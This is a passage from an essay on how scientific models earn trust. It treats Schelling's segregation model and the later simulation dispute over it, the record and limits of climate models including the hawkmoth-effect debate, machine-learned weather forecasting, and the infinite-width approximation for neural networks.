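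Sosinskiy and Reich, with Justin Wiltshire and Carl McPherson, also studied fast-food restaurants in 36 large American counties where the minimum wage had reached $15 or more by early 2022. They found substantially higher pay and no loss of jobs. But $15 is a much larger share of a typical wage in Mississippi than in San Francisco, so the result does not apply to a national minimum at that level. Most of the evidence also covers only a few years, and an owner who keeps his staff this year may replace them with machines when he next refits the kitchen.

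Even several studies that find no job losses from a minimum wage cannot establish what a larger rise would do. The town with one employer has 750 jobs with no minimum wage and 750 with a minimum of $12.50, so a researcher who compared the two would correctly report that the law had not reduced employment. But raising the minimum by another $1.50 would eliminate 150 jobs.

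## Schelling's model of segregation: isolating one cause

The American economist Thomas Schelling built a model of a city that has no rents, landlords or streets. People from two groups live on a board and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. He wanted to know whether individual choices could separate the groups even if nobody wanted them separated. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, warned that the numbers from his board were unlikely to match anything in the real world. He never offered the board as a way to predict how segregated a city would be, whereas economists do use the competitive model of the labour market to predict employment.

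### A few moves on a small board

Each square holds one person or nobody. A person has up to eight neighbours, the people on the surrounding squares. She is content if at least a set share of them belong to her own group. If not, she moves to the nearest empty square where she would be content. People take turns and don't try to guess what the others will do.

Suppose everyone wants at least a third of their neighbours to be like them. The board below has six Xs and six Os, and the dots are empty squares.

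| Start | After one move | After three moves |
|---|---|---|
| `X X O O X` | `X X O O X` | `X X O O ·` |
| `X · O X O` | `X X O · O` | `X X O · O` |
| `· · O O X` | `· · O O X` | `X X O O ·` |

At the start, only the X in the fourth column of the middle row is discontented, because just two of his eight neighbours are Xs. He moves two squares to the left, where three of his six neighbours are Xs. But the Xs in the two right-hand corners had been content only because he lived next to them. They now have no X neighbours, so they cross the board to the empty squares at the bottom left. The share of neighbouring pairs who are alike rises from 52 per cent at the start to 73 per cent at the end. The groups have separated completely, although everyone would have accepted being outnumbered two to one.

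Schelling's board had 208 squares and 138 people, and he made the moves by hand. When everybody wanted at least half their neighbours to be like themselves, 43 people were discontented at the start. In one run, the average share of like neighbours rose from about half to just over 80 per cent, and the share of people with no neighbour from the other group rose from about 10 to 40 per cent.

When people wanted at least about a third of their neighbours to be like them, Schelling called the resulting segregation "slight". They ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, or less than 60 per cent. Later accounts usually report more segregation. *Emergence* (2025) states that a demand of 30 per cent is enough to produce segregation, and in the version of the model included with the teaching program NetLogo, that demand typically leads to about 70 per cent like neighbours.

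Part of the discrepancy arises because neighbours come in whole numbers. Someone with eight neighbours who wants at least 30 per cent to be like her needs three, whereas Schelling's people were satisfied with two. On a full board filled at random, 3.5 per cent of people away from the edges have fewer than two like neighbours, 14 per cent have fewer than three, and 36 per cent have fewer than four. *The Third State of the Schelling Model of Residential Dynamics* (2009) also warns that papers use slightly different versions of the rule. Small details of the rule matter most when people demand about one third, so that is an awkward example to quote.

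Schelling also tried other motives. In one version, people wanted three neighbours of their own group and didn't care who else lived nearby, yet over 75 per cent of neighbours still ended up alike. Nobody could tell from the finished board whether people had avoided the other group or only sought the company of their own. He concluded that observers usually cannot infer motives from the pattern of segregation.

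### Shutting out the other causes

Schelling deliberately left out two other causes of segregation, organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and conceded that individual choice might matter least of the three. In American cities, many property deeds forbade sale to black buyers until the Supreme Court made these clauses unenforceable in 1948, and federal agencies discouraged mortgage lending in black neighbourhoods. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation actually arose in America.

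Mäki's account of isolation gives a reason for leaving out other causes of segregation. He compares a theorist to an experimenter, who excludes unwanted causes with a vacuum pump or a sealed room. The theorist excludes them by assuming, for instance, that every house costs the same and no landlord turns anyone away. These assumptions are false, but what the theorist learns about the remaining cause may be true.

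For Cartwright, isolating a cause is useful if the cause has a stable power, or "capacity", that it still contributes when other causes are acting. Gravity pulls on a pendulum's bob in the same way with or without air. Likewise, a preference for similar neighbours would have to keep pushing people apart in a city with rents and mortgage lenders. In 2009 she doubted that models like Schelling's can establish that a cause has such a capacity. Economists have few general principles to work from, so they have to add a good deal of structure to derive a result, and the result may depend on that structure. On Schelling's board, it might depend on the number of empty squares or the rule about who moves where.

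Michael Strevens argued in his 2008 book *Depth* that a false assumption in a good explanation marks a factor that makes no difference. For example, some derivations of Boyle's law assume that gas molecules never collide. They collide constantly, but the law would hold either way. Schelling's square plots may be harmless in the same way, but his omission of landlords is not, because discrimination made a large difference to real cities. By Strevens's standard, the model is a poor explanation of segregation in Chicago, though it could explain segregation in a city where nobody discriminated in selling or letting houses.

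Weisberg counts Strevens's and Cartwright's views as versions of minimalist idealisation, which keeps only the core causes. This describes what Schelling did, but it does not justify using his model to explain segregation in any actual city. A minimalist must already know that preferences are a core cause, and Schelling could not learn that from his checkerboard.

### An imaginary city

The economist Robert Sugden doubted in 2000 that Schelling had isolated anything. Schelling invented a city, much as a realistic novelist invents characters who behave as real people might, rather than starting with Chicago and removing the landlords. Sugden calls such a model a credible world. We reason from it to real cities by analogy, as we might reason from Chicago and Detroit to Cleveland. If mild preferences separate people in many imaginary cities, that gives us some reason to think they do so in real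 ones. The strength of that reason depends on how similar the imaginary cities are to real ones, and Sugden has no formula for measuring the similarity.

In 2009 Till Grüne-Yanoff made the weaker claim that we can learn from the model even if it represents no city. Many people had believed that segregation must come from strong prejudice or organised discrimination. The model is a counterexample, so it should make them less confident that either is necessary. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, one that shows how something could come about without showing that it came about that way.

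The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Schelling's board as a typical toy model, meaning an extremely simplified model that usually predicts poorly and seems to serve other purposes. It also says philosophers disagree about whether a model that represents nothing can teach us anything about the world. Doubt seems partly justified in Schelling's case. If the Xs and Os behaved unlike any real person, their separation would give nobody a reason to change their mind about cities. Grüne-Yanoff's argument therefore seems to need the model to be at least somewhat credible in Sugden's sense. Researchers can test how credible the Xs and Os are by asking real people where they would live.

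### What people say about their neighbours

The geographer William Clark did this in *Residential Preferences and Neighborhood Racial Segregation* (1991), using surveys from several American cities. The preferences had a different shape from those Schelling assumed, but Clark found they supported Schelling's general point. Most groups wanted more neighbours of their own kind than other groups would accept, so stable mixed neighbourhoods were unlikely. But Clark took for granted that people have a threshold, a share of like neighbours below which they leave and above which they don't care.

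The sociologists Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, questioned the threshold. They used surveys from Detroit in which interviewers showed people cards with rows of houses occupied by black and white families. In 1976, the share of white respondents who said they would move into an area fell from 71 per cent when it was 7 per cent black to 50 per cent at 21 per cent black, 26 per cent at 36 per cent black, and 16 per cent at 57 per cent black. By 1992 the last two shares had risen to just over 40 and 28 per cent. Most black respondents preferred mixed areas. Bruch and Mare found no sharp break in either group's answers.

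They then simulated a city with 250,000 homes, 15 per cent of them empty, and two groups of equal size. They measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of one group that would have to change districts for every district to have the same mix. With a threshold at one half, the index rose to a high level. When each home became steadily more attractive as the share of like neighbours increased, the index levelled off at about 0.1. They reported equally low figures for the preferences from the surveys. They concluded that preferences cause high segregation only if people have thresholds, and that the surveys show people don't have them.

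### The error and what caused the difference

Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008) tried to reproduce this conclusion in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* and found that it was wrong. They wrote their own program in two programming languages and got high segregation from both steadily rising preferences and survey preferences. Mare eventually acknowledged the mistake to them.

Schelling's people never move anywhere they dislike, but Bruch and Mare's sometimes do. The chance that a person chooses a given empty home is proportional to

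e^(βF(x))

where x is the share of like neighbours there, F is how much she likes that share, and β is the weight of her preference relative to chance. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is very large she always takes the home she likes best. For a threshold at one half, F is 1 if x is at least one half and 0 otherwise. For a steadily rising preference, F is simply x.

Bruch and Mare's main comparison set β at 1. At that value, someone choosing between a home with 60 per cent like neighbours and one with 40 per cent picks the first 73 per cent of the time if her preference has a threshold, but only 55 per cent of the time if it rises steadily. The comparison therefore changed the strength of people's response as well as its shape. Bruch and Mare had also tried values of β up to 55, at which the odds in favour of the first home are about 60,000 to 1, but an error in their code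 hid the segregation that this produces.

A simpler case shows why the strength matters. Take two neighbourhoods, each at first occupied by one group only, and let everyone choose again in every round. If m is the share of each neighbourhood that still belongs to its original group, then in the next round it is

1/(1 + e^(−β(2m − 1))).

With β at 1, the share falls from 100 per cent to 73, 61 and 56, and eventually to 50. Each mistaken move makes the next one a little more likely, because it makes the two neighbourhoods more alike. With β at 3, the share falls to 95 per cent, then 94, and settles at 93. The share settles above 50 per cent only when β is greater than 2. Mathematically, this is the mean-field theory of a magnet again, with chance in place of heat.

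Bruch and Mare (2008) replied in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*. They admitted the coding error and accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation, but maintained that the shape of the response still matters. If β is below about 5, thresholds produce more segregation than steadily rising preferences. People with thresholds don't notice small changes, so a few mistaken moves have no further effect, whereas with steadily rising preferences the effects accumulate. At higher values of β, both kinds of preference produce high segregation, but it takes longer with thresholds. Van de Rijt and colleagues had found more segregation without thresholds at high β, but they had stopped their simulations after a million steps. Bruch and Mare ran theirs for up to 20 million, and the gap shrank steadily.

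Van de Rijt and colleagues also reported that people segregate even if they like an evenly mixed neighbourhood best, provided that they respond strongly to small changes and would rather live entirely among their own group than entirely among the other. Bruch and Mare objected that these simulated people were fully satisfied only at exactly 50 per cent, so a single arrival would spoil a perfect neighbourhood. Black people in Detroit were much less particular, and at least 85 per cent would have lived in any neighbourhood that was between 29 and 86 per cent white. When Bruch and Mare gave everyone the preferences of black respondents, the index stayed at about 0.1, but it became very high when they used the preferences of white respondents.

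The corrected results vindicate Schelling on thresholds, but they do not show that mild preferences segregated Detroit. White respondents there did not have mild preferences, since in 1976 five out of six would not have moved into an area where they were slightly outnumbered. The dispute also gives some support to Cartwright's worry. The effect of a preference depends on how often people act against it, and Schelling's model seemed to isolate that effect only because its rule assumed they never do. Robustness analysis revealed this dependence only because a second team rebuilt the program.

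### Predicting a city

In *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms* (2015), high-school students played a version of Schelling's game. They segregated when rewarded for having similar neighbours, as simulations had predicted. They did not segregate when rewarded for diversity, although the simulations had predicted a good deal of segregation in that case too.

Evidence from real neighbourhoods is mixed. Schelling also modelled tipping, in which white residents leave rapidly once the share of other residents passes some level. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, tested this model on American census data from 1970 to 2000 and found that it largely failed, because more white people left very white areas than mixed ones. Using similar data, David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein had found in 2008 that white population growth dropped suddenly in most cities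 once minorities made up between 5 and 20 per cent of a neighbourhood. They estimated a separate tipping point for each city from the data, so their result supports the idea of tipping more than any particular threshold.

Schelling's board supports a claim about what mild preferences can do. It also suggests that segregation may outlast its original cause, since nobody wants to be the first to move into an area where the other group predominates. Neither claim predicts how segregated Detroit will be. To predict that, a researcher would need each group's preferences and an estimate of β from actual moves, because survey answers may not show how closely people follow their preferences when they also have to consider practical needs such as getting to work. She would also need a map of where each group lives now, house prices and incomes, the number of empty homes, and some measure of how often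 landlords and lenders turn people away. Bruch and Mare suggest that prices may act as a real threshold, since a family cannot choose a house it cannot afford. The simulation would also have to measure time in years, whereas a step on the board corresponds to no particular length of time.

Comparing the simulated index with the real one requires care, because the index is usually higher when districts are smaller. In 1990 it was about 0.87 for black and white residents of the Detroit area, measured across census tracts of roughly 4,000 people, while the simulated districts had 100 homes each. Even a match would not show that preferences were responsible. If preferences and discrimination could each have produced 0.87 alone, a simulation that contains only preferences would fit Detroit just as well if discrimination had been the main cause. A researcher could better tell them apart by using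 the model to predict how the index would change after a city began to enforce its laws against housing discrimination, then checking the prediction against the next census.

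## Climate models: good global predictions and disputed local ones

Climate models have a good record on global temperature, but philosophers disagree about how much that record supports local predictions. In 2009, for example, the British government published probabilities for how much London's summer rainfall would change by the 2080s. People who plan drains and reservoirs must act on such figures decades before anyone can check them. Philosophers also disagree about whether small errors in a model's equations make its probabilities useless.

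### What fits in a grid cell

Climate modellers divide the atmosphere and ocean into boxes called grid cells. A computer uses the general physics of fluids and heat to calculate how air, water and heat move between neighbouring cells, in steps of a few minutes. With cells 100 kilometres wide, about 51,000 columns of them cover the Earth. Each atmospheric cell has a single temperature, humidity and wind.

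Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2013), who criticise how people use these models, note in *Probabilistic Forecasting* that all of London shares one set of numbers, the Andes are not realistic, and the southern half of Florida and many islands are missing. Smaller cells help, but halving their width quadruples the number of columns and roughly halves the time step, so the calculation takes about eight times as much computation.

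A thunderstorm a few kilometres across disappears inside a cell. Modellers cannot simply leave it out, because storms carry a great deal of heat and water upwards. They use a stand-in formula, called a parameterisation, which estimates the effect of a small process from the averages for the whole cell. One widely used formula for cloud cover comes from the Swedish meteorologist Hilding Sundqvist:

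C = 1 − √((1 − H)/(1 − H₀))

Here C is the share of the cell that clouds cover, H is the cell's relative humidity, and H₀ is the humidity at which the first clouds appear. If H₀ is 0.8, clouds cover 13 per cent of the cell at a humidity of 85 per cent and half of it at 95 per cent. No law of physics sets H₀ at 0.8, so modellers adjust such numbers until the model's clouds and heat balance look like the real ones.

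The adjustment matters because clouds have large effects. On balance they cool the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre, while doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4. If warming weakened this cooling by a twentieth, that alone would add about a quarter as much heat as the doubling.

### One column of air

Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald made a famous estimate in 1967 with a much simpler model. A single column of air represented the average of the whole Earth, with no oceans, continents, winds or seasons. They calculated how much radiation each layer absorbed and gave off. Wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5 degrees Celsius per kilometre of height, they mixed the layers until it fell at exactly that rate. This mixing stood in for all the world's rising air. They held cloud cover and relative humidity fixed.

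In Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 model, doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface by 2.4°C when relative humidity was fixed, but by only 1.3°C when the amount of water vapour was fixed. Warmer air can hold more vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so the assumption about humidity accounted for nearly half the warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, now gives a best estimate of 3°C for the warming from a doubling, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

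A model this crude could come this close because winds move heat around the planet without adding to it. The average surface temperature depends mainly on the radiation that arrives and leaves, which the model includes. Manabe and Wetherald also found that the stratosphere would cool while the surface warmed. Satellites and balloons have since recorded both changes, whereas a brighter Sun would have warmed both the stratosphere and the surface.

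Some of the model's apparent accuracy is luck, because its errors partly cancel, as they do with the pendulum's bob and wire. Carbon dioxide averaged 322 parts per million in 1967 and about 413 in the decade to 2024. The model's figure of 2.4 degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide implies 0.8 degrees of warming from that rise, and the Earth warmed by about one degree. But the 2.4 degrees includes warming that takes centuries to appear because the oceans heat slowly, so the calculation should have come out too high. It also leaves out methane and the other greenhouse gases, which makes it too low, and the sunlight reflected by air pollution, which makes it too high.

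### Old projections and the thermometer

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues tested 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, against temperatures measured afterwards. The modellers could not have adjusted their models to fit those later measurements. In 10 of the 17, the projected warming was statistically indistinguishable from the measured warming.

A climate model's projections depend on assumed emissions, which the model does not predict. Hausfather and his colleagues therefore also compared projected and observed warming per unit of extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases and other influences. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. The middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 overestimated warming by about half, largely because it assumed too much methane and too much of the refrigerant gases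 that governments restricted soon afterwards. With the right inputs, Hansen's model would have done much better. The 17 projections are not independent tests, since some come from the same model with different assumed emissions.

Sea-level projections have a similar record. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the IPCC's mid-1990s projection with satellite measurements. The IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9. But it had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors must have offset part of that underestimate. This is a reason for caution about projections for later decades, when ice sheets may contribute a larger share of the rise.

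The record is worse for regional patterns. Most models predicted that the eastern tropical Pacific would warm along with the rest of the ocean, but it cooled slightly between 1979 and 2020. Robert Wills and colleagues reported in 2022 that hardly any model run reproduced the observed pattern. This kind of error barely changes the predicted global average, but it can shift predicted rainfall on several continents.

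### Models that warm too fast

Research centres built a new generation of models for the IPCC's 2021 report, and some produced more warming than expected. In these models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually caused between 1.8 and 5.6 degrees of warming. Mark Zelinka and colleagues found that 10 of the 27 models they examined exceeded 4.5 degrees, previously the top of the IPCC's likely range. They traced most of the increase over earlier models to clouds, especially low clouds outside the tropics, which thinned out more in the new models as the world warmed.

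One of the hot models, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reproduced the warming of the twentieth century reasonably well. Jiang Zhu and colleagues then ran it for the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. It simulated a world more than 11 degrees colder than before industrialisation, but evidence from sediments and ice suggests about 6 degrees. They traced the error to the treatment of ice in clouds, including an unjustified limit on the number of ice particles. After they corrected it, the model's predicted warming from doubled carbon dioxide fell from over 5 degrees to about 4, and the model still reproduced the twentieth century.

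The IPCC had usually weighted all models equally in its projections of global temperature. In 2021 it gave more weight to models that matched past warming, and combined them with separate evidence about how strongly the Earth responds to carbon dioxide. Hausfather and others urged researchers who study floods or harvests to stop averaging all the models together. Favouring some models seems sensible, but once scientists have used the record of past warming to choose among models, it can no longer serve as an independent test of the ones they chose.

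Models can also respond too weakly to carbon dioxide. Satellites show that the Earth has been taking in heat faster and faster since 2001. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported that the models with the weakest response, particularly those below 2.5 degrees, failed to reproduce this trend.

### Probabilities for every 25 kilometres

The 2009 UK climate projections, UKCP09, gave probabilities of changes in temperature and rainfall for squares 25 kilometres wide. Frigg and colleagues read one of the maps as giving London a 50 per cent chance of losing between 20 and 30 per cent of its summer rain by 2080 under a medium emissions scenario. Strictly, the map showed a central estimate, meaning that the fall was as likely to be larger as smaller. A companion program simulated plausible daily weather for squares 5 kilometres wide.

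To get probabilities from a model, scientists run it many times with different settings and call the set of runs an ensemble. Some ensembles vary the starting weather, but the Met Office varied 31 uncertain numbers in its model's stand-in formulas and gave more weight to versions that matched past climate. Philosophers call any error that no choice of those numbers could remove structural model error. The Met Office estimated its size by comparing its model with 12 others from around the world.

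This last step is the weak one, because the other models also represent mountains coarsely and use stand-in formulas for clouds, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. The same problem limits robustness analysis in ecology. A few decades of rainfall records can't settle the matter either. British summers were about a fifth wetter from 2008 to 2017 than in 1961–1990, but a wet decade can easily occur during a long-term trend towards drier summers.

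### Two equations for a fish pond

The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and their co-authors think the trouble goes deeper than coarse mountains. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate it with a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most that the pond can hold. A modeller believes that next week's value is

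4r(1 − r).

This equation, the logistic map, is chaotic, so a small difference between two starting values roughly doubles each week on average until it can grow no further. The real pond follows a slightly altered equation:

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The true equation looks very different from the modeller's, but it simplifies. If the modeller's equation gives y for next week, the true value is y − 0.02y(1 − y). The two values never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week, which is half a per cent of the pond's capacity. The error is structural because replacing the modeller's 4 with another number would not make the equations agree.

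Suppose both ponds start 30 per cent full.

| Week | Modeller's equation | Real pond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

A careful forecaster would run her model from many starting values that fit her count of the fish, rather than just one, and turn the results into probabilities. If her count is accurate to within 0.0001, her model gives values between 0.42 and 0.48 after eight weeks. The true equation gives values between 0.32 and 0.37 from the same starting values, so she would be certain of a range that excludes the correct answer.

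Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting points and sorted the results into 32 equal ranges. The two clouds overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. They then repeated this with 2,048 different starting clouds. After eight weeks, the modeller's probabilities were about right in only a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as bad as in the first run.

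Even the four-week forecasts were bad enough to bankrupt a casino. Frigg and colleagues imagined one that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead and sets its odds by the modeller's probabilities, so that an event with a probability of one in a hundred pays a hundred times the stake. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each. Each always bets a tenth of his money on events in one band of probability, and none knows more than the casino. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had multiplied their money at least tenfold. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game for all 2,048 starting clouds, it went bankrupt within a few rounds in most runs and lasted no more than 40 in any. The losses come from events that the modeller wrongly considers very unlikely. The casino survived when it never paid more than five times the stake, which amounts to treating no event as less probable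 than one in five.

Sensitivity to starting values is called the butterfly effect, and Smith's colleague Erica Thompson named the corresponding sensitivity to a model's equations the hawkmoth effect. Frigg and colleagues consider the hawkmoth effect worse, because an ensemble can cover all the plausible starting values, but nobody can list all the possible equations or say how probable each one is. They conclude that when a model is nonlinear, meaning that effects in it are not proportional to their causes, even the slightest structural error undermines its probabilities as a basis for bets, insurance premiums or public policy. Climate models are nonlinear and certainly contain structural errors.

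The guide *Sensitivity Analysis* traces the underlying worry to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who held that an inference from a model is reliable only if it remains nearly correct when the model's assumptions are only nearly true. Simon's principle of continuity and Laymon's condition for gases impose much the same requirement.

### Whether the effect is general

Eric Winsberg, a philosopher of science, and several co-authors have disputed these conclusions. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that small structural differences sometimes matter enormously. For example, a week or more before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the European model correctly forecast that it would head towards New York, while the American one forecast that it would head out to sea. But they deny that mathematics shows such large effects to be normal.

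Frigg and colleagues had based their general claim on theorems about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if, for every other system close enough to it, some continuous stretching turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. Many systems are not stable in this sense. But Nabergall and colleagues point out that a system counts as unstable if this condition fails for just one nearby system. Instability doesn't determine how large the errors become, or how soon. The solar system is structurally unstable, but astronomers predict it very well. The theorems also don't establish how common unstable systems are. Unstable systems could lie arbitrarily close to every other system and still be rare, just as fractions lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line but a point picked at random is almost never a fraction.

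This part of the reply seems right, and the fish pond example supports it. Both fish equations rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0 as r increases, and a continuous stretching turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. Their forecasts still drift apart, so the cause must be that chaos magnifies each week's small error. A modeller's pond that starts at 0.2996 instead of 0.3 stays within 0.01 of the real pond for all eight weeks. If the forecaster had allowed for an error of 0.001 in her count, her cloud would have included the truth, but her forecast would have been a vague 0.19 to 0.72.

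Nabergall and colleagues also call the altered equation a special choice. They prove that adding a small enough multiple of any bounded function to the original equation keeps the error in one step tiny. So many equations can be made this way that some are bound to give predictions that quickly diverge from the original's, while others stay close forever. The researchers see no reason to think that the errors in climate models resemble the one in the pond example.

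The objection is fair about climate models, but less so about the pond. Replacing the modeller's 4 with 3.98 is a very ordinary change, and it causes an error of at most 0.005 after one week. But starting from 0.3, the changed model gives 0.64 after six weeks, where the original gives 0.32. In a system this chaotic, most small changes would probably cause similarly large errors. Using the pond to represent the climate is more questionable than the choice of 3.98.

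Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the case as an argument by analogy and look for differences that weaken it. One is that the pond forecast is for a particular week, while a climate projection is for averages over many years and how they respond to greenhouse gases, whatever the weather was at the start. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) also discuss this difference in an earlier version of their paper. Frigg and colleagues had noticed that the pond's two clouds look alike again after 16 and 32 weeks, once their starting points no longer matter. They reply that nobody can count on this in general, and that the real climate has no settled long-run state to return to while people are changing it.

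Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and restate their position that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how good its probability forecasts can be. This claim is narrower than the one about every nonlinear model with the slightest error, because it covers only models with structurally unstable dynamics.

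The two sides still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Frigg and Smith's group want anyone who offers probabilities from a nonlinear model to argue first that the model is structurally stable, which hardly anyone can do for a climate model. Winsberg's side wants evidence case by case and thinks a general suspicion would do harm. Frigg and colleagues say their argument casts no doubt on human-caused warming, because basic physics and observation support it. Nabergall and colleagues reply that scientists cannot attribute the warming to people without a model of what would have happened without human influence, so an argument against all such models would damage that conclusion too.

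The two sides are closer on London's rainfall than the tone of their dispute suggests. Nabergall and colleagues agree that regional projections are particularly difficult, but blame known faults, such as coarsely represented terrain, rather than tiny errors that chaos magnifies. In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer think Frigg and colleagues overstate the general problem and underrate the statistical tools for handling it, but have found a serious limitation in climate science. Whether the cause is known faults or chaos, someone designing a drain has reason not to take a probability for a 25-kilometre square at face value.

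### Adequate for what, and checked how often

The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued since 2009 that scientists should try to confirm that a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, such as estimating global warming by 2050 to within half a degree, rather than try to confirm the model as a whole. Scientists already know that parts of the model are false, so evidence cannot show that the whole model is true. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, frames the hawkmoth dispute in these terms, as a question about which purposes climate models can serve.

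In a 2020 paper, Parker added that a model's adequacy depends not only on how well it represents its target but also on who uses it, by what method and in what circumstances. A detailed model that takes a year to run is inadequate for a decision due next month. Manabe and Wetherald's column was adequate for estimating the average warming from carbon dioxide, but it cannot predict the warming in London because it does not distinguish between locations.

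On Parker's view, a good fit to past data supports a model's adequacy only if an inadequate model would probably have fitted worse. The American model with the faulty cloud ice matched twentieth-century data both before and after the repair, so that match was poor evidence about its clouds, and the ice age was a better test. But judging models by their adequacy does not make evidence easier to get, and there is very little for predictions of rainfall in the 2080s.

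*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) sorts uses of models by whether anyone can check the results in time. In "weather-like" tasks, forecasters repeatedly compare predictions with outcomes, and so learn how far ahead and in which conditions they can trust the model. In "climate-like" tasks, people must make the decision before they can see the outcome. They then easily slip into what the paper calls model-land, where they treat frequencies in a simulation as probabilities in the world and assign zero probability to events the model cannot produce.

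The fish forecaster doesn't know the true equation, so she cannot calculate how much wider to make her cloud. But if she made a forecast every week, she would soon see the fish repeatedly falling outside it, and could widen it until they didn't. Weather services do something similar when they add random disturbances to their ensembles to allow for errors in the equations. Nobody can tune a forecast for the 2080s this way, because it can't be repeatedly checked against what happens.

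Thompson and Smith describe how aid agencies in the START Network use weather forecasts. The agencies have 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and where to send it. Before the 2018 heatwave in Pakistan, forecasts were reliable several days ahead, so the agencies could act on them. Where forecasts have no record of reliability, Thompson and Smith would prefer that the agencies ignore them, even if nothing better is available.

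For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith recommend expert judgement about how far to trust a model. In its 2013 report the IPCC took the range that contained 90 per cent of the model results for global temperature in 2100, and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance, not 90 per cent, of falling inside it. This correction is rough, and nobody can yet check it either, but the range alone would not show readers how uncertain the experts are. Thompson and Smith also doubt that more detail always helps. Each new process interacts with all the others and needs adjusting again, so adding it can make a model less accurate.

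### Forecasts without equations

In weather forecasting, trust in a model can now rest almost entirely on checking its predictions. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing regular forecasts from a neural network called AIFS, and in July it added an ensemble version. AIFS learned from about four decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and it contains no equations for wind, pressure or heat. It is therefore a phenomenological model, meaning one fitted to observed regularities without describing the mechanism behind them.

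The centre reported that AIFS beat its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20 per cent. In December 2025 the American weather service introduced its own machine-learned models. A 16-day forecast from these models needs about 0.3 per cent of the computing that the service's conventional model uses. The service said the first version was better at longer-range forecasts of hurricane tracks but worse at predicting their strength. Forecasters can be this specific because they can compare their predictions with new weather every day.

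These systems still depend indirectly on physics. AIFS learned from records produced by a physical model, which filled the gaps between observations, and the centre uses a physical model to work out the current weather before AIFS makes its forecast.

Their record is also weaker evidence that they can predict weather that has hardly ever happened. In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues trained a network on data with all the strong hurricanes removed. It underestimated the strongest hurricanes, but did better if its training data included equally strong storms from another ocean. In the same year Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several machine-learned models with the European physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly every forecast range.

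A warmer climate will bring more record heat, and the regularities that a network learned from the past forty years of weather may no longer hold. Lucas gave a similar warning that relations between inflation and unemployment may not hold after a change of policy. Weather forecasters would discover such a failure within days and could retrain the network, but a planner who used it to estimate London's rainfall in the 2080s could not check the estimate for decades.

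## Simplified models of neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. The number of neurons in a layer is the layer's width. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes all of them slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. The engineers who build a network know all its equations exactly, unlike scientists who model the climate. But a large language model, which predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, has billions of weights, so nobody can tell from the equations alone what training will produce. Researchers therefore study simpler models of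 networks, much as physicists do with gases.

### Infinitely many neurons

One such model makes the layers infinitely wide. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that training then becomes a problem mathematicians can solve. A network with a single layer of n neurons shows why. Let its output for an input x be

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢx)

where σ is the neuron's function and the weights aᵢ and wᵢ start as random numbers of about size 1. Suppose training has to raise the output by 1. If it moves every weight aᵢ by about 1/√n in the helpful direction, the n small changes, each divided by √n, add up to about 1. With 10,000 neurons each weight moves by about 0.01, and with a million by about 0.001. The wider the network, the less any weight has to move.

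For such small movements the output is almost a straight-line function of the weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·(p − p₀)

Here p is the list of all the weights, p₀ their starting values, and f₀ the output at the start, while g(x) lists how strongly the output responds to each weight at the start. Like replacing sin θ with θ for a pendulum, the step is accurate while the movement is small, and infinite width makes each weight's movement infinitely small.

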